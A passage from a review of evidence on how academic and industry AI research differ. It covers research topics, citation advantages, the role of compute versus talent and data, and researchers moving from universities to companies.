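Academic papers also combined topics in less conventional ways, while papers with at least one industry author tended to stick to familiar combinations. Houssard measured this by comparing how often two topics appeared in the same paper with how often they would have if the links between papers and topics had been shuffled at random.

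About 23% of the academic papers in the sample had gone from arXiv to formal publication, compared with 14% of mixed papers and 5% of industry-only papers. Academics also published faster and in a wider range of venues. Houssard attributes this to career pressure to publish, which academics feel more than company researchers do.

CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its GPUs, made up about 5% of the programming languages found in projects that mixed academia and industry, but about 3% in academic projects and in industry-only ones. Since companies working alone used it about as much as universities did, the difference may have more to do with the kinds of projects the two sectors do together than with access to hardware.

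The sample includes only papers with public code, so it usually leaves out papers that consist of a theorem and its proof. If many academics had left large-scale experiments for pure theory, this study would have missed them.

### Theory and methods

None of these studies counts theory papers by affiliation, so the common claim that academics have moved to theory-led work is untested.

The closest evidence is indirect. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* reports that academics emphasise efficiency, robustness and theoretical mechanisms, while companies emphasise applications and deployment. But it supports this with examples rather than counts. Tsinghua University's specialities include knowledge distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, and Carnegie Mellon's include robotic grasping and finding causes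 in data. Most of these are methods rather than theory, and two universities are too few to represent all the others.

Klinger and colleagues' data are weak evidence against a large move towards theory. The share of AI papers on topics typical of statistical machine learning, such as Bayesian inference, fell slightly from the mid-2010s to 2020. Academics wrote most AI papers, so a large move into this more mathematical area should have raised its share. But statistical methods are not the same as theory, and some theory papers are about deep learning.

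There is more evidence on methods. Of the foundation-model papers in Hao and colleagues' data, 47.4% mainly introduced an algorithm, a category that includes new model designs and training techniques. Another 31.7% were empirical studies of existing models, and 1.5% offered software tools. Most of the rest presented datasets or benchmarks.

These shares also combine both sectors, but the academic share must lie between 29% and 64%. About 3,090 papers introduced an algorithm. If every paper led by companies and other organisations had done so, academics would still have led about 1,425 of them, or 29% of all academic-led papers. If academics had led all 3,090, the share would be 64%. Method-led work is therefore common among academics who study foundation models, but the data are not enough to determine whether it has become more common or whether academics do more of it than companies.

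Academics may also have moved to building benchmarks, which are neither theory nor new algorithms and which the usual argument leaves out. A benchmark requires many test questions but no training run, so it suits a group with little compute. Benchmarks rose from about 10% of papers in 2022 to 18% in 2025 across the 22 conferences covered by *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval*. These figures, too, are not broken down by sector.

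Researchers could test the theory claim properly by recording whether the main result of each paper in a large sample is a theorem, an algorithm, an experiment or a dataset, then comparing academic and company authors year by year. Hao and colleagues have already sorted papers by type of contribution and recorded affiliations, so adding a category for theory would be a small change to their method. The sample would need to begin well before 2022, since costs had been rising for years by then.

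### Retreat, dependence or convergence

A good test of the three predictions has to separate academics from companies and follow their topics over time, but few of the studies do both.

| Study | Separates academics from companies? | Follows topics over time? |
|---|---|---|
| Besiroglu and colleagues, compute words | Yes | Yes, through words in abstracts |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, BERT | No | Yes |
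| Hao and colleagues | For paper totals and GPU numbers, but not for research stage | Yes, from 2022 to 2024 |
| Klinger and colleagues | Yes | For the field as a whole |
| Movva and colleagues | Yes | For the field as a whole |
| Houssard | Yes | No |
| Khanbayov and Kurban | No | Yes |

The evidence best fits the view that academics depend on models pre-trained by others. At least a quarter of academic-led papers at major conferences in 2024 concerned foundation models, and over 80% of academic-led papers on these models dealt with something other than pre-training. Both figures are inferred from combined data, but they could be off by a wide margin without changing the conclusion.

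Academics build very few of the largest models, but the field as a whole has probably not retreated from studying them. Particular groups may still have done so. For example, if a researcher who once trained the best translation models switched to work that needs less compute while three newcomers began to study ChatGPT, the totals would show only growth.

Academic and industry researchers now study more similar broad subjects because both have turned to language models, but their specific questions still differ. Academics are more interested in health, social effects and uses outside language processing. The two groups' interests align more closely mainly when they work in joint teams.

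Popularity may have affected academics' choice of subject more than cost has. Training costs were high and still rising in 2023, yet researchers from other fields began to study language models in large numbers that year. They could do so because the models were useful, widely discussed and cheap to query. Cost seems to have had more influence on which part of the work they did than on which subject they chose.

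Paper counts can't show what those researchers would have done with more compute. If a group wanted to pre-train a large model but couldn't afford to, and instead wrote about how to phrase questions for an existing one, it would still appear in all of these datasets as active in large-model research.

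## Whose work is cited more, and does compute explain it?

Papers with company authors are cited more than purely academic papers. Papers that report using more powerful hardware are also cited more, but the link is weak and probably explains only part of the companies' lead. Academic papers draw on more unusual combinations of sources, which may or may not mean that their ideas are more original.

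### The companies' lead

*The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) compared academic-only, industry-only and mixed papers from about 50 AI conferences between 1995 and 2020. It counted a paper as highly cited if it ranked in the top 10% of papers from its year by citations over the next five years.

Industry-only papers from 2015 were about 74% more likely than academic-only papers to be highly cited. If 8% of academic-only papers were highly cited, for example, about 14% of industry-only papers would be. Papers with both academic and industry authors were the most likely to be highly cited.

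The comparison ends with papers from 2015 because the data end in 2020 and each paper needs five years to collect its citations. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, and the most expensive language models came after that, so the lead may be larger or smaller today.

Liang and colleagues also counted notable language and vision models through 2022. In that year, industry teams produced 25 and academic teams produced two. The paper describes all of these as state-of-the-art, meaning they beat earlier models on some test. However, as with other lists of notable models, some of the 25 may have qualified through citations or wide use instead.

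### Team size and reputation

Company papers might get more citations because their teams are larger or their authors better known, so Liang and colleagues adjusted for team size, the average number of years since the authors' first papers, and the authors' average h-index. An h-index of 20 means that 20 of an author's papers have at least 20 citations each. The table shows the estimates for the first three years after publication as percentages, assuming that the researchers used natural logarithms.

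| Adjusted for | Industry-only papers' lead over academic-only | Mixed papers' lead over academic-only |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 63% |
| Team size | 22% | 51% |
| Team size, seniority and h-index | 21% | 41% |
| Team size, seniority, h-index and subfield | 20% | 39% |

Larger teams explain some of the citation lead of industry-only papers, but author reputation explains almost none of it. Reputation explains more of the lead of mixed papers, whose senior authors had the highest h-indexes. Liang and colleagues write in one passage that the mixed papers' lead disappears after adjusting for team size and reputation, but in their table it only shrinks.

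Adjusting for h-index may hide some of the effect of compute, because a researcher who has had access to a large cluster for ten years may have a high h-index partly because of it. The adjustment also doesn't account for the employer's reputation. Liang and colleagues suggest that people may cite large companies' papers because they seem more reliable.

The researchers think companies owe their lead to data, computing power and people. This is speculation, since the study did not measure how much compute any paper used.

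### Citations and hardware

Hao and colleagues had hardware data for some of the foundation-model papers they studied. In those papers, the number of GPUs was only modestly correlated with citations. Total processing speed, which also depends on how fast each chip is, was more strongly correlated.

Mean citation counts are a poor guide here because a few papers get most of the citations. The foundation-model papers had a mean of 40 citations but a median of eight. If 99 papers had eight citations each, a single paper with about 3,200 would raise the mean for all 100 to 40. A university's mean can therefore depend mostly on whether its researchers wrote one of the few highly cited papers.

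The papers also had different amounts of time to collect citations, because Hao and colleagues counted citations up to March 2025 for papers from 2022 to 2024. Newer papers tend to use faster chips but had less time to be cited, which could make the link between chip speed and citations look weaker than it is.

The evidence on acceptance is thinner because it comes only from ICLR, the one conference of the eight that publishes its rejections. Accepted and rejected papers there used similar hardware.

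In their conclusion, Hao and colleagues claim that projects with more GPU power generally produce more advanced models and are more likely to get into top venues. But they did not measure how good the models were, and their acceptance data offer little support for the claim about top venues. In the introduction, they also link GPU access to higher acceptance rates at all eight conferences, although seven of the conferences did not release the rejected papers needed to test this.

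Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, dealt with several of these problems. They collected 13,921 papers from three leading language processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. For each paper that gave enough detail, they took the largest hardware setup it described and calculated

Capability = number of GPUs × peak speed of one GPU

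They then ranked each paper's citations against those of papers on the same topic from the same year. This keeps a few highly cited papers from dominating the results and avoids comparing old papers with new ones. The main analysis covers 2,194 papers from 2020 to 2023 and adjusts for the conference, team size and number of organisations.

A tenfold increase in capability was associated with a rise of 3.5 percentile points (95% interval 1.3 to 5.8). If the link is causal, using 40 GPUs instead of four would move a paper from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd or 54th. Capability explained only an extra 0.4% of the variation in rank. Chen and colleagues also tried a different ranking, based on OpenAlex's broader classification of fields, and found a rise of 1.3 points that was not statistically significant.

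A tenfold increase in hardware capability was associated with 61% more citations on average in raw counts, but only 19% more on a logarithmic scale, which gives less weight to the most-cited papers. This pattern makes sense if powerful hardware does little for a typical paper but improves the chance of a very highly cited one.

Even so, most papers with powerful hardware were not highly cited. Each year, the fifth of papers that reported the most computing power accounted for 84% to 90% of the total reported, but only 27% to 32% of the citations. About 14.5% of these papers were among the most cited tenth for their conference and year, compared with 9.1% of the others.

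Chen and colleagues found that success was linked more consistently to the number of GPUs than to the use of newer chips. A tenfold increase in GPUs was associated with 1.7 times the odds of winning a paper award, although only 111 of 5,357 papers had won one. This partly conflicts with Hao and colleagues' finding that processing speed matters more than the number of chips. The two studies cover different papers, but Chen and colleagues' result is probably more reliable because Hao and colleagues did not adjust comparably for topic, year or team size.

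### How much of the lead could compute explain?

The two sets of results allow a rough estimate. Chen and colleagues found that papers with at least one industry author reported about 85% more capability than other papers from the same year and conference and on the same topic. If a tenfold increase goes with 19% more citations on the logarithmic scale, an 85% increase should go with

1.19^(log₁₀ 1.85) ≈ 1.05

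or about 5% more citations. Liang and colleagues' adjusted lead was 20% for industry-only papers and 39% for mixed ones. Even with the fivefold hardware gap that Besiroglu and colleagues found at NeurIPS 2021, the same calculation gives only about 13%.

This estimate could be too low because Chen and colleagues knew what hardware a paper described but not how long it ran. Such imprecise measurement usually makes a link look weaker than it is. Only 38.5% of papers gave both the type and number of GPUs, and papers that use a company's model over the internet may report no GPUs. The two studies also cover different fields and years.

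The estimate could also be too high, because well-funded groups have other advantages besides hardware. Chen and colleagues checked some of these in a sample of 2,077 papers. When they adjusted for the authors' earlier citations, the team's experience and the visibility of its institutions, the gain from a tenfold increase in capability fell from 3.1 to 2.7 percentile points. Adjusting for whether the authors had released code or other materials hardly changed it further. These factors therefore explain little of the link between hardware and citations, at least in language processing.

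Liang and colleagues split papers by mixed academic and company teams according to where the first and last authors worked, since these two usually lead a project. Papers led by company researchers were the most likely to be highly cited. Those led by academics were less likely to be, even though they had company co-authors, which suggests that working with someone who has access to a company cluster isn't enough to attract citations. However, companies may reserve their largest machines for projects that their own staff lead, so compute could still be part of the explanation.

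### Money, tools and self-citation

AI papers that declare funding from any source tend to be cited more than papers that declare none. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) used the acknowledgements in about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences to identify who had funded the work. The median number of citations was 86 for industry-funded papers, 44 for papers with other funding, and 10 for papers with no declared funding.

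These groups do not correspond to industry and academia. An industry-funded paper may come from a professor with a grant from Google, while a paper by Google's own staff may mention no funding. Companies may also prefer to fund researchers who are already successful, in which case the money would not be the reason for the citations.

Two other figures in the study make the effect of industry funding look larger than it is. Gnewuch and Ruas report that 12% of industry-funded papers had a high impact, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of unfunded ones. These percentages match each group's h-index divided by its number of papers, which for industry is 570 / 4,801. An h-index grows more slowly than the number of papers, so this method tends to give smaller groups higher percentages, and the industry-funded group was by far the smallest. Gnewuch and Ruas also claim that the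 type of funding accounts for 13.3% of the variance in citations, but they took this number from a correlation of 0.133. The share of variance is the square of the correlation, which is about 1.8%.

Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that useful tools are one reason for the high citation counts. Their example is PyTorch, a free software library from Meta that researchers use to build neural networks. Many cite the paper that introduced it, whatever their topic. Building and maintaining such a library takes good engineers, but not necessarily a huge training run.

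Companies could also inflate their citation counts by citing one another. Liang and colleagues found that industry teams favoured papers by other industry teams more than academics favoured papers by academics. Gnewuch and Ruas grouped papers by funding and found the reverse. Industry-funded papers cited each other about two percentage points more often than average, but the other groups favoured their own work even more.

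A preference of two points can't explain much. Suppose industry-funded papers are a tenth of all papers and would normally get a tenth of all citations. If industry-funded authors gave them 12% instead, their total share would rise to

0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 12% = 10.2%

which is only 2% more citations than before.

Publicity is harder to rule out, because none of these studies measured it. A large company can promote a paper through press releases, a popular blog or a product launch. To separate the effect of publicity from that of compute, researchers would need to compare company papers that used similar hardware but received different amounts of publicity when they came out.

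### Differences among companies

Large companies all have more compute than a typical university, yet some get far more citations than others. Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023), in *Who is leading in AI?*, examined 66,175 papers with authors at leading AI companies, published between 2010 and June 2023. They counted each paper's citations in its year of publication and the next three years. Google and Microsoft had the most citations in total. OpenAI had the most per author, with about 96 a year, compared with 47 at DeepMind and 26 at Microsoft.

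OpenAI, Google and Meta, which did well on several of the citation measures, had also done some of the largest training runs, so compute may partly explain the differences. But these companies also hired many of the field's best-known researchers, and a comparison of about two dozen companies can't separate the two effects. Cottier and colleagues did not include universities in their comparison, but they cite a finding by Klinger and colleagues that papers involving companies get about twice as many citations as other papers.

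OpenAI's figure also shows how much such rankings can depend on which papers are counted. The catalogue that the researchers used had missed many of OpenAI's papers. When they added 82 of them, OpenAI's citations per author fell from 163 to 96. They also had to remove a 2017 reprint of the 2012 ImageNet paper. The reprint had more than 18,000 citations, and the catalogue had credited it to OpenAI because Ilya Sutskever, one of its three authors, had since moved there.

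Chinese companies such as Tencent and Baidu had far fewer citations per author than the leading American ones, although this may have changed. According to the United Nations University, China had 33 of the world's 100 most cited AI papers in 2021 and 41 in 2024, but that count is not limited to companies.

### Which papers replace earlier work?

Citations can also indicate whether a paper has replaced the work it builds on. Liang and colleagues used a disruption index, which is usually written as

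D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the references. If F is 6, B is 4 and R is 10, the index is (6 − 4) / (6 + 4 + 10) = 0.1. The index ranges from −1 to 1, where 1 means that all the later papers cite the paper and none cite its references.

Industry papers scored about 42% higher on average than academic papers. A percentage is a poor measure of this difference because scores range from −1 to 1 and can be close to zero. An increase from 0.010 to 0.014, for example, would be 40% but tiny on that scale. The evidence is also a little weaker than the paper reports, because it gives a p-value below 0.001, while its test statistic of 2.75 implies about 0.006.

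Tools also tend to score high on the index. The most disruptive papers in the dataset include PyTorch and Adam, a popular method for adjusting a model's parameters during training. Researchers who use Adam often cite it without citing the older methods it improved on. Industry's higher score may therefore partly reflect the software and standard techniques that companies release.

### Are academic papers more original?

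Academic papers come out ahead on atypicality, which measures how unusual a paper's combinations of references are. Liang and colleagues looked at every pair of journals or conferences in a paper's reference list. They compared how often each pair occurred across all papers with how often it would occur if the references were shuffled at random:

z = (actual number − expected number) / standard deviation

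Suppose a computer vision conference and a hydrology journal appear together in 40 reference lists, but randomly shuffling the citations would produce an average of 100, with a standard deviation of 20. The pair's score is (40 − 100) / 20 = −3, so the combination is unusual. Two computer vision conferences might have a score of +80, because many papers cite both.

A paper that cites five venues has ten pairs of venues, whose scores might be −3, 2, 5, 9, 14, 20, 31, 40, 55 and 80. Atypicality depends on the most unusual tenth of the pairs, which here is the single pair scoring −3. Conventionality depends on the median, which is 17. This paper would count as novel because of one odd pair, even though most of its pairs are ordinary.

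In 2020, the median atypicality of academic papers was 2.8 times that of industry papers, but this doesn't mean that academic papers were 2.8 times as original. Medians of −2.8 and −1 would give the same ratio as medians of −280 and −100, and a ratio means very little if one of the medians is close to zero.

Academic papers remained more atypical than industry papers after Liang and colleagues adjusted for team size, seniority, h-index and subfield, though the gap shrank by about a fifth. The adjusted gap between robotics and language processing was more than twice the gap between academia and industry. Robotics researchers draw on a wider mix of venues, so a fairly routine robotics paper can look more novel than an original paper about language.

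The most atypical papers include ones on a system that recommends crops, a model that predicts water data and a guide to software malpractice for technology companies. Several of these papers apply AI to another field and cite that field's literature. Such work can be valuable, but it doesn't necessarily contain a new idea about AI. A new model design could also look conventional if the paper introducing it cited only the usual machine learning conferences.

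Some of the contrast between companies' more disruptive papers and academics' more atypical ones may come from the measures themselves. *Innovation by Displacement* (2025) analysed about 41 million papers from all of science and found that those with more atypical references tended to be less disruptive. A group that scores high on one measure will therefore often score low on the other, whether or not it has much compute.

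However, some independent evidence supports a real difference. Klinger and colleagues found that academic papers covered a wider range of topics than company papers. Houssard cites their study and one other as evidence that AI research increasingly focuses on a limited number of tasks and methods, especially when companies are involved. Academics seem to explore more widely, but it is much less certain that their ideas are more original.

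It is also unclear whether a shortage of compute contributes to this. According to Liang and colleagues, academic papers have been more atypical than industry papers since about 2010, around the time deep learning took off. That timing is equally consistent with academics moving toward problems that companies ignored and with companies concentrating on a few profitable topics while academics carried on as before.

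Unusual work does not seem to have brought academics more citations. Earlier research on other sciences found that highly novel papers are cited less at first but eventually catch up with conventional ones. In AI, academic papers stayed behind even as they got older. Liang and colleagues suggest that the field may move so fast that a paper overlooked at first is out of date before anyone finds it.

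## Is compute the main constraint on academics?

In a large American survey from 2022, AI researchers reported dropping projects more often for lack of people or data than for lack of compute, and academics answered much like company researchers. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that compute is academics' main constraint. But few of the people contacted replied, the survey predates ChatGPT, and those who used the most compute answered differently.

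### The Georgetown survey

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) ran the survey and published the results twice. A 2023 report by Micah Musser and colleagues mentions more than 400 researchers, while *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita et al., 2024) mentions more than 500. Both numbers are correct because 410 people finished the questionnaire and another 123 answered part of it.

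The team collected email addresses for 27,172 people at American institutions who had published in 20 leading AI journals and conferences between 2016 and 2021. It added 3,894 people with AI jobs in industry, whom it found through LinkedIn. Gelles and colleagues give no response rate, but if the team wrote to everyone, it was about

533 / (27,172 + 3,894) ≈ 1.7%

With 410 randomly chosen people, most percentages would be accurate to within about five points. The bigger worry is that the 98% who didn't reply might have answered differently. People who care about GPUs may be more willing to answer a survey about them, while people who run large secret projects at companies may prefer not to. According to CSET's *Compute Survey 2022*, the main results stayed the same when the team added 47 responses collected through its networks. That is only mildly reassuring, because people in the team's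 networks may not resemble those who ignored its emails.

When the survey asked people about their most significant project of the past five years, about 90% said that "specialized knowledge, talent, or skills" had been very or extremely important, compared with 52% for "large amounts of compute" and 51% for "unique data". The wording favours talent, because almost any good project needs skill, but plenty don't need a *large* amount of compute. The question also leaves out any projects that a lack of compute prevented.

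In answer to another question, about 52% said they would first hire researchers, programmers or engineers if their project's budget doubled, and about a fifth said they would first buy compute. These answers show what a modest sum is most useful for, which may not be what a researcher lacks most. An extra $100,000 would rent about 67,000 GPU hours at $1.50 each, around 1% of what the Swiss team needed to train Apertus, so someone who badly wanted to train a large model might still sensibly hire a programmer.

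Compute was a common constraint on respondents' projects, though not the most common one. The most useful survey question was how often, over the past two years, a shortage of compute, data or available researchers had led them to reject, revise or abandon a project. They had rejected and abandoned projects less often for lack of compute than for lack of data or researchers. They had revised projects for lack of compute about as often as for lack of researchers, and 76% had revised projects for lack of compute at least "sometimes". Only 43% had never rejected a project for lack of compute.

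### How academics compared with industry

Academics spent less on compute than company researchers for their most compute-intensive project, but the GPU hours they reported were not significantly different. Many academics use machines that their university has already paid for, so their spending can look low even when they use a lot of compute.

GPU hours are a rough measure too, because an hour on an old chip counts the same as an hour on a new one. About 18% of industry researchers gave neither hours nor cost, twice the share among academics. Gelles and colleagues also compared ranks, as Hao and colleagues did for GPU numbers in papers. A few enormous company projects hardly affect a comparison of ranks.

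In a CSET talk about the results, Musser distinguished a general gap between industry and academia from the advantage of a few very rich technology companies. The survey is evidence against a large general gap in 2022. Only 120 of the complete responses came from industry researchers, so the survey provides little evidence about the richest companies.

Academics were more likely than company researchers to say that their need for compute had grown faster than their access to it over the past two years. But they were not significantly more worried that a lack of compute would limit their contributions over the next decade.

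### Would people who changed topic still report a shortage?

One respondent wanted more compute but added, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". This person had adapted to a shortage, so they might truthfully report few problems with compute.

The survey could easily miss such people because it covered only projects rejected in the past two years. A professor who switched from training large models to a cheaper topic in 2018 might have had nothing to report by 2022. The 43% who had never rejected a project for lack of compute could include some of these professors, along with many people who never wanted to do large-scale work. The earlier survey by Lee and colleagues may have had the same limitation.

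Heavy users worried more about future access to compute, changed their plans more often for lack of it and were more likely to make it their first spending priority. Academics who used the most compute worried more than any other group. Gelles and colleagues suggest that people who choose compute-intensive topics naturally want more compute, but the people most affected by rising costs are also a small part of the sample. The top band in one comparison started at 50,000 GPU hours, less than a hundredth of what it took to train Apertus.

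The main survey also predates ChatGPT. It went out in June 2022, about five months before ChatGPT's release, to people who had published by 2021. In an op-ed about the results, Musser warned against basing policy on "a few important but anomalous language models". By 2024, more than a third of papers at eight leading conferences were about foundation models, so language models were no longer such an unusual subject. But many of those papers used only a few GPUs, so the topic's growth doesn't prove that compute has become the main constraint.

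More recent figures describe access to compute but don't rank it against other problems, and a researcher who is unhappy with their GPUs may still need a good programmer more. *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (2025) cites a survey in which 66% of scientists rated their satisfaction with their computing at three out of five or lower, and only 10% had state-of-the-art hardware. These may be the same researchers whom *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* describes as typically having about four GPUs and no cloud budget, so the two papers should not count as independent evidence.

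The answer probably also depends on the country. *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* reports that only 5% of African AI researchers have the computing power for complex tasks. The Georgetown survey covered only the United States, where even a poorly equipped university may be able to offer some GPUs.

### People

If talent is the scarcer resource, one likely reason is that companies hire so much of it. Industry's share of new North American AI PhDs, almost 70% in 2020, was 70.7% in 2022, according to 爱范儿's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), which cites Stanford's AI Index. Academia's share fell from 41.6% in 2011 to 20% in 2022, though universities may have hired about as many new PhDs as before if the total number doubled over those years.

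Companies also hired about eight times as many AI professors a year from American universities as they had in 2006, though the 2006 number was small. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) summarises research by Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin, who counted 221 professors at North American universities who took industry jobs between 2004 and 2018, or about 15 a year. Each departure can affect many students, and the paper reports that universities that lost more tenured AI professors later produced fewer AI entrepreneurs.

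Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021), in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, examined who leaves. They used about 786,000 AI papers from 2000 to 2020 to reconstruct researchers' careers from the affiliations on their publications. They then estimated each academic's chance of moving to industry in a given year with a Cox model, which has the form

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(βx)

Here h₀(t) is the baseline rate of leaving after t years, x is a characteristic such as working on deep learning, and β is its effect. If β were 0.2, for example, deep learning researchers would leave at about 1.22 times the rate of otherwise similar colleagues.

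Deep learning researchers were more likely to leave, as were people whose work had more impact. We would expect this if they needed companies' compute, but also if companies offered the most money to people with these skills. Jurowetzki and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell these motives apart because they had no data on salaries.

In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) linked the publications of 42,000 American AI researchers to confidential employment records. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. In 2015 dollars, pay for the top 1% in industry rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021, while pay for the top 1% in academia rose from $301,000 to $392,000.

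Few researchers left universities each year, though the share rose from 2.2% around 2010 to 3.4% by the early 2020s. Among those under 40, it was 6.6% in 2021. About 70% of those who moved to industry were still there five years later, so even a low yearly rate can add up to a large loss.

Akcigit and colleagues compared people who left academia with similar people who moved from one university to another. Three years after the move, those who left published about 65% fewer papers a year and earned 63% more, relative to the comparison group. Among scientists in general, the pay advantage was only 23%. Pay is therefore a strong alternative explanation for the departures.

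Large companies attracted more of these researchers after Google published the transformer in 2017. The yearly rate at which academics under 40 moved to big, long-established firms rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while the rate for other employers stayed flat. These firms had a lot of compute, but they could also pay very well. The category excludes companies less than 20 years old, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The study counts any employer outside higher education as "industry", and researchers over 45 often went into healthcare, where many employers are unlikely to have large clusters.

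Companies also tend to recruit people who have just succeeded. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) compared researchers whose papers a leading AI conference accepted with similar researchers whose papers it rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top technology company by 2 to 6 percentage points over the next one to three years. An accepted paper is unlikely to suddenly increase a researcher's need for GPUs, so this effect probably comes from better job offers. Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that moves to these companies result in about 1,000 fewer public AI papers a year.

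### Why professors say they leave

Accounts from 2026 mention compute more directly. In *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, a Chinese article based on reporting by The Information, 张 names several professors who had joined AI companies that year, including Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford, who went to Meta. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said it would be very hard to give up a company's research resources and return to students with very limited equipment. He expected most colleagues on leave at AI companies to stay there.

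Money is another reported attraction of industry. The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026) reports the concerns of Sarah Soule, the head of Stanford's business school, and gives compute, data and the prospect of lucrative stock market listings as the attractions. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* mentions a reported Meta offer of $250 million over four years to a single researcher.

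Some of the researchers leaving come from fields that have traditionally needed little compute. In *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*, Tiku (2026) reports that Jacob Tsimerman, a University of Toronto mathematician, announced a move to OpenAI minutes after winning his field's most prestigious award. Tiku also reports that Google and Anthropic had hired three leading economics professors since May. These researchers probably did not move because their universities were short of GPUs, though they may have wanted access to the companies' models.

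Most academics in CSET's 2022 survey did not consider compute a major factor that could make them leave for industry, though heavy users of compute were more likely to call it an important reason. The survey may understate the effect of compute, since the academics who cared most about it may have already left. News stories have the opposite bias because they focus on famous people who did leave.

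### Data

Companies collect data by running their products. A search engine records what people click on, and a chatbot company can learn from the questions users ask and the answers they reject. Jurowetzki and colleagues point out that such data are hard to share with universities for technical, legal and privacy reasons. But companies can't always use the data they have. WhatsApp users sent about 100 billion messages a day in 2020, but encryption prevents the company from reading them.

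Better data can also reduce the need for compute. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small language models with each year's public datasets and published training methods from 2019 to 2025. They measured how much less compute the newer ones needed to reach the same benchmark performance. Better data accounted for a 12-fold gain and better models for a 3.7-fold gain. If the two gains multiply, a team using the public data and methods of 2025 would need only about a forty-fourth of the compute that a 2019 team needed:

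12.0 × 3.7 ≈ 44

All of these datasets were public, so academics could benefit from the gain as much as companies. The experiments were small, using at most 10¹⁹ FLOP per model, and tested the models on fairly easy questions. They don't show how much a large company's private data would add at a much larger scale.

The Georgetown respondents may have had a different problem in mind. Several who wrote about data said they struggled to find well-cleaned and well-maintained datasets, and one asked for more access to personal data. The internet text that companies use to train chatbots is little help to a researcher who needs labelled hospital scans. The main constraint can therefore be data in medical AI and compute in language modelling.

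### Know-how

Even with enough chips and text, a university team would lack some of what leading companies know about training. Companies publish less than they once did about how they select data, design models and keep long runs stable. They have even withheld pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that when OpenAI published its loss figures in November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that they would give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood.

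Anthropic responded in December with its own figures. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress, which means getting more capability from the same amount of compute, has dominated the recent growth in model capabilities. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

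The Georgetown respondents had expected a change in this direction. About 59% strongly agreed that more compute had driven AI progress over the previous decade, but only 40% expected it to do so over the next one. For better algorithms, the figure rose from 31% to 53%. People who develop algorithms have a reason to think algorithms will matter, and according to Gilbert + Tobin's *The AI innovation race*, CSET warned that self-interest may have influenced these answers.

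机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. Outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute the models took. Estimates inferred from benchmark scores, such as Epoch AI's for some earlier Claude models, are especially likely to be too high.

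This narrows the gap somewhat. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. At the same price per operation, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $98 million, or nearly ten years of the Kempner Institute's computing budget, and would take the institute's whole cluster about five years. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take only six months. At that size, a rich university's main problem might be not knowing how to train a frontier model with so little compute.

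Kaplan's two statements are consistent because researchers need compute to discover better algorithms. A company that wants to find out which of 50 ideas makes training more efficient has to train models with each of them, often at several sizes, and most of the ideas will fail. Denain and Wu found that final training runs account for only a minority of companies' spending on research compute. Much of a company's know-how therefore comes from experiments that a university could not afford to repeat.

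Engineers also supply this know-how. One Georgetown respondent wrote that AI computing systems are so poorly standardised that researchers would need technical staff to help them switch systems. The survey counted hiring programmers and engineers as spending on talent, but a professor might want them mainly to make better use of GPUs.

In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, an essay written with Bharat Chandar, Frazier (2026) adds that company staff also have the advantage of using models months ahead of those available to the public. If these models help with coding and experiments, a company researcher can do more than an academic with the same number of GPUs.

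### How to separate the causes

The causes often multiply each other. Suppose a company has ten times as much compute as a university and private methods that make each operation five times as useful. The university would need 50 times its current compute to match the company. Buying ten times as many GPUs would still leave the university a factor of five behind, and if the company published its methods instead, the university would still be a factor of ten behind.

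The constraints on academics also cause one another. If a professor leaves to use a company's cluster, the department loses a supervisor, and its remaining staff may report a shortage of talent even though the original cause was a lack of compute. A shortage of talent can also limit compute, because a university has little reason to buy a large cluster if nobody in the department can run it. Most of these problems stem from a lack of money, since an organisation with enough of it can hire engineers, pay for data and rent chips.

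Researchers could estimate how much compute matters in academics' decisions to leave by asking them to choose between hypothetical jobs with different salaries, GPU allowances and freedom to publish. If a professor were equally happy with $300,000 and four GPUs or $200,000 and 500 GPUs, the extra GPUs would be worth $100,000 a year to that person. Real job offers would be more convincing evidence, but companies and candidates usually keep the details private.

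A randomised trial could test what holds back researchers who stay in academia. A funder with more good applicants than places could give some groups extra GPUs, some an engineer, some both and some neither. The table shows invented results for the share of groups that go on to train a large model.

| | No engineer | Engineer |
|---|---|---|
| No extra GPUs | 5% | 10% |
| Extra GPUs | 10% | 40% |

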